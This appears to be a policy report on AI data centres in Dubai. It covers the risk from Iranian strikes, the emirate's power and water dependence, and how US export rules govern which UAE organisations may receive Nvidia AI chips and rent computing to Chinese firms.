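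Dubai's authorities have confirmed one minor incident involving a technology company. In early April, Iran said it had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but Dubai Media Office called the claim "fake news". A day later, the office said debris from an intercepted missile or drone had fallen on the front of Oracle's building in Dubai Internet City, a business district, without injuring anyone, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. There is no report that Oracle's cloud service stopped. The quick reversal is a reason to treat official denials of damage with some caution.

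A drone attack on Dubai's power or desalination plants could shut down a data centre without hitting it. In September 2025 the Jebel Ali and Al Aweer power stations together made up 64 per cent of Dubai's generating capacity, and plants at Jebel Ali made up 99 per cent of its desalination capacity, according to DEWA (2025). The Hassyan plant has since reduced Jebel Ali's share of desalination to about 88 per cent. A photograph published with Kahn's article shows smoke over the port of Jebel Ali after a reported strike on 1 March. Data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, but these are a poor substitute for a damaged power station and can't replace the water supply. Spreading servers over several buildings in Dubai doesn't help much if they all depend on the same plants.

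Developers have mostly carried on with their projects. Khazna kept to its plan to open the Abu Dhabi campus in late 2026, and DIEZ and VOLT UAE announced the Dubai Silicon Oasis project the month after the strikes. DEWA gained 72,718 customer accounts in the year to June 2026, so the war did not stop Dubai growing. But a developer that has announced a project can still back out if it has not yet ordered equipment.

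Much less is public about insurers and customers. Standard property insurance usually excludes war damage, so owners need separate cover, and its current price in Dubai is not known. Customers can protect themselves by keeping a second copy of their systems abroad, though UAE banks and government bodies may have to keep some data in the country. Those customers could use a data centre in Dubai as a backup to one in Abu Dhabi. The war may therefore have made Dubai less attractive for one very large AI cluster but increased demand for smaller sites.

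### Which limit comes first

Supporters of the UAE's AI plans often describe its electricity supply as an advantage over countries where developers wait years for a grid connection. The argument is stronger for Abu Dhabi, which has a nuclear station and gas, than for Dubai, which has little gas of its own and depends on outside supplies. Dubai still has an advantage at the scale of its present projects, because DEWA could probably supply all 330 MW from its existing plants.

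Even if Dubai's grid has gigawatts to spare, a particular plot may not have enough power. A 100 MW site would probably need its own 132-kilovolt substation, and DEWA commissioned two at that voltage in the third quarter of 2025. If several developers wanted connections at once, they might have to wait.

Night-time power would probably be the first physical limit on a cluster of 1 GW or more, and that limit would tighten towards 2030. The evidence does not show what would limit the projects Dubai has announced. Heat makes them more expensive to run but does not prevent them, and neither generating capacity nor water looks short. The remaining possible limits are local grid connections and whether tenants and lenders will accept the risk of another attack. A signed lease at Dubai Silicon Oasis would be the first good evidence that customers will commit to a new site in Dubai after the strikes.

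## Who in Dubai may receive and use US AI chips?

Since 10 July 2026, the US terms for shipping AI chips to the UAE have depended on who receives them. A shipment needs no licence if the final recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved organisations. The old licence requirement still applies to everyone else. The July rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, sets no separate terms for Dubai or Abu Dhabi.

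### The approved list

The list is Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the US export regulations. It has three categories, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access* (2026).

| Approved recipients | What they may receive without a licence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | AI chips and some other sensitive goods | Excludes state-owned corporations, and agencies' contractors and grantees |
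| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | AI chips only | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | AI chips and some other sensitive goods | No expiry date |

The "other sensitive goods" come under a standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization, which the United States gives to trusted destinations. For example, Microsoft can use it to bring in thermal cameras to guard a data centre, but G42 can't.

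The expiry date is 270 days after BIS filed the rule for publication. BIS said that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their approval. It did not define a US company, so it is unclear whether G42 could qualify by moving its headquarters or would also need different owners. The list has no exception for a company that has become American, so G42 would probably need BIS to act before 6 April even if it had already moved. Chips delivered before that date could presumably stay where they are, because the licence requirement applies to exports and transfers, but new deliveries would need a licence.

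### How an unlisted company can get chips

A company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision depends on US security and foreign policy interests and on the company's record of complying with export rules. BIS then has five days to tell the company the decision. If the Secretary approves the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company.

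This route may matter more to some UAE companies than the country's improved status, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It had added no companies by late August, when the list in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) still had the original ten. None of the Emirati companies on the list was from Dubai. Seven weeks is too short to judge how strict BIS will be.

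An unlisted company can also have its supplier apply for an ordinary licence (Morrison Foerster, *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, 2026). Microsoft built up its stock of chips in the UAE this way before July. However, BIS does not promise to answer these applications within 30 days. BIS expected the July rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, so the rule matters mainly to a few very large buyers.

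### How the list applies in Dubai

Microsoft's planned space in du's data centre is the simplest case. Microsoft and its subsidiaries are approved, so they could fill the building with Nvidia chips without a licence. du is not approved, but that shouldn't matter if it only provides the building, power and cooling. If du bought the servers itself and leased them to Microsoft, the two companies would have to establish which of them was the final recipient. du would need a licence or its own approval to run an AI cloud on its own chips.

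G42 can probably use its approval in Dubai too, although the list leaves its address blank. A note below the list allows approved companies to receive goods at any of their UAE addresses, but it mentions only goods sent under Strategic Trade Authorization, which G42 and Core42 don't have. This looks like a drafting slip, because nothing else in the rule confines them to Abu Dhabi. A more practical problem is that the list doesn't name Khazna, the G42 company with data centres in Dubai. The list extends the American companies' approval to their subsidiaries, but not G42's. Khazna could house chips belonging to G42 or Core42, but a supplier would be taking a risk by treating Khazna itself as an approved buyer.

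It is less clear whether a Dubai government department, such as Dubai Police, may receive the chips. BIS approved "government agencies of the UAE" and gave only federal examples. The phrase could cover the emirates' governments, since they are arguably part of the UAE's system of government and BIS did not explicitly exclude them, as it did state-owned corporations. But elsewhere the same regulations define the agencies of a "cooperating government" as those of its national government. That definition does not govern the UAE list, but it makes it somewhat more likely that BIS meant only federal agencies. A department that wanted AI chips would be wise to ask BIS first.

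Moro Hub is almost certainly outside the government category, because it belongs to DEWA, which the Dubai government controls, and BIS excluded state-owned corporations. Running servers for a government department would not qualify it, because BIS excluded contractors too. DEWA would need a licence or a place on the list to install its own AI chips at Warsan. Huawei's work at the solar park might come up in an application, since BIS considers an applicant's record, though the July rule does not bar companies that have Chinese suppliers. DEWA could avoid applying by renting Warsan to Microsoft or Oracle, which could bring their own chips.

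The same applies to a colocation company that BIS has not approved. Equinix can rent space in Dubai to an approved customer that owns its servers, but it would need a licence to import AI chips and rent them out itself. BIS approved eight American companies by name, not all American companies, and in August the eight did not include Equinix or the AI developer Anthropic.

### Who is the end user of a rented chip?

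All these cases depend on the meaning of "end user", because even one unapproved end user brings back the licence requirement. The regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods. When an Emirates NBD employee runs a model on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft has received the chip, but the bank is in some sense using it.

BIS probably regards the cloud company as the end user. If cloud customers counted as end users, Microsoft could use licence-free chips in Dubai only to serve other approved organisations, which would defeat much of the purpose of approving a cloud company. BIS's earlier policy also supports this reading. It concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*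 (2026). The argument is weaker when one customer has a whole cluster to itself for years and controls what runs on it, because that customer looks much more like the user of the chips. The July rule does not settle whether such a customer is the end user.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's old policy on cloud computing, a Chinese company that could not get a licence to buy Nvidia chips could rent them in a third country. The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026.

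The rule applies to AI chips sent to a data centre anywhere in the world. The sender needs a licence if it knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include Russia, Iraq and Lebanon, which all have companies doing business in Dubai. BIS will consider applications case by case.

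"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830 TPP per chip

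12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kW, so 758 H100s need about 1 MW. Each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB300 systems has a TPP of about 60,000, so only 200 are needed to reach the threshold, and they would fit in three racks.

A cluster of 758 H100s is large for an ordinary business but small for an AI developer. It could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in about two weeks, but would take years to train the largest models of 2026. The first phase of Moro Hub's solar park site could hold about ten times as many chips, so even a modest Dubai data centre could exceed the threshold if it rented mostly to Chinese AI companies.

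Operators can't easily avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as though they were one facility. A cloud company that gave a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Dubai and 500 in Abu Dhabi would need a licence if the two sites were linked. It is less clear whether separate Chinese customers count together. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies", so a cautious operator would count their computing power together.

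The rule also covers chips that are already in place. If a Dubai data centre buys chips for local banks and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change. Even approved companies need this licence, because under the July rule a place on the list does not override the end-use controls in Part 744 of the regulations, where BIS put the new control. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into Dubai without a licence but needs one to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese company.

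A data centre that was already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. No Dubai operator is known to supply a Chinese customer on this scale, but cloud companies rarely publish such contracts.

Recommender systems, which choose the products or videos shown to shoppers or social media users, are exempt. A Chinese shopping app could therefore rent thousands of chips in Dubai to recommend products to customers in the Gulf, but it would need a licence to train a language model on them. The exemption may be hard to police, because the same hardware can do both jobs and a cloud company often can't see which one its customer is running.

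### Chinese cloud companies in Dubai

Alibaba Cloud faces a much older and stricter rule if it wants its own chips in Dubai. Sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply AI chips to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed in May that this rule was still in force. These subsidiaries get no 12,000,000 TPP allowance, so even one controlled chip needs a licence. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) set a presumption of denial for these companies, including those outside China, which means BIS refuses licences by default.

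Alibaba Cloud can still sell computing in Dubai using Chinese chips, or American chips that are too weak for the controls to cover or that it obtained before the controls began. It could also rent American chips from another cloud company, up to the November threshold. Huawei's work for Moro Hub does not count towards that threshold, because Huawei was supplying the data centre rather than renting computing power from it.

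### Does the UAE still need licences after November?

The November rule created a legal question about the most powerful chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) describes how the July rule treated two classes of chip differently. For the less powerful class, BIS named the UAE in the regulations. For the more powerful class, which includes the H100, it relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS was not enforcing that requirement for most countries, but announced that it would keep enforcing it for the UAE.

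In November BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries (D:1, D:4 and D:5) and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The UAE is not one of the five added countries, and in July BIS removed it from D:4, the group through which the earlier requirement had applied to it. Unless the amended regulations name the UAE separately, unlisted companies in Dubai could now import the most powerful chips without a licence but would still need one for weaker chips.

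BIS probably did not intend the UAE license requirement to lapse. It described the new country requirements as "in addition to the current license requirements", and it has not announced any further opening to the UAE. A lapse would also make the approved list nearly pointless. The requirement therefore probably still applies, but that depends on the exact wording of section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) as amended. A supplier should check that wording, not a summary of the rule, before sending chips to an unlisted company in Dubai.

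If the requirement has survived, some American companies can now get chips more easily in Singapore than in Dubai. In the five newly restricted countries, which include Singapore, BIS exempts any company headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. Equinix could use that exemption in Singapore, but in Dubai it would need a licence or a place on the list.

### The dispute over diversion and MGX

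The main objection to licence-free shipments is that BIS cannot examine each sale before the chips leave. Dubai re-exports large volumes of goods through its ports and free zones, so a dishonest buyer has many ways to send servers on. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows why American officials worry. It provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026).

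In the July rule, BIS said that the UAE has become a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and that an American export control officer is stationed there to work with the local authorities. G42 has also made commitments to Microsoft on customer checks and security. These safeguards are reasonable for a few large, closely watched buyers, but they would be less convincing for dozens of small companies in Dubai's free zones, which may be why BIS kept the list short.

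BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Abu Dhabi could therefore also lose its access to chips if a large diversion case occurred in Dubai.

The treatment of MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, is harder to defend on security grounds. MGX is not on the approved list, but BIS said in the July rule that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the company. BIS gave no reason, and it offered no such assurance to any other unlisted company, including DEWA, Moro Hub and du, which would also have to apply for licences. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, also chairs MGX. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a business linked to President Trump's family, to invest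 $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Democratic senators have called this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies. There is no public proof that the investment influenced the rule, and MGX's role in financing American AI projects is another possible explanation.
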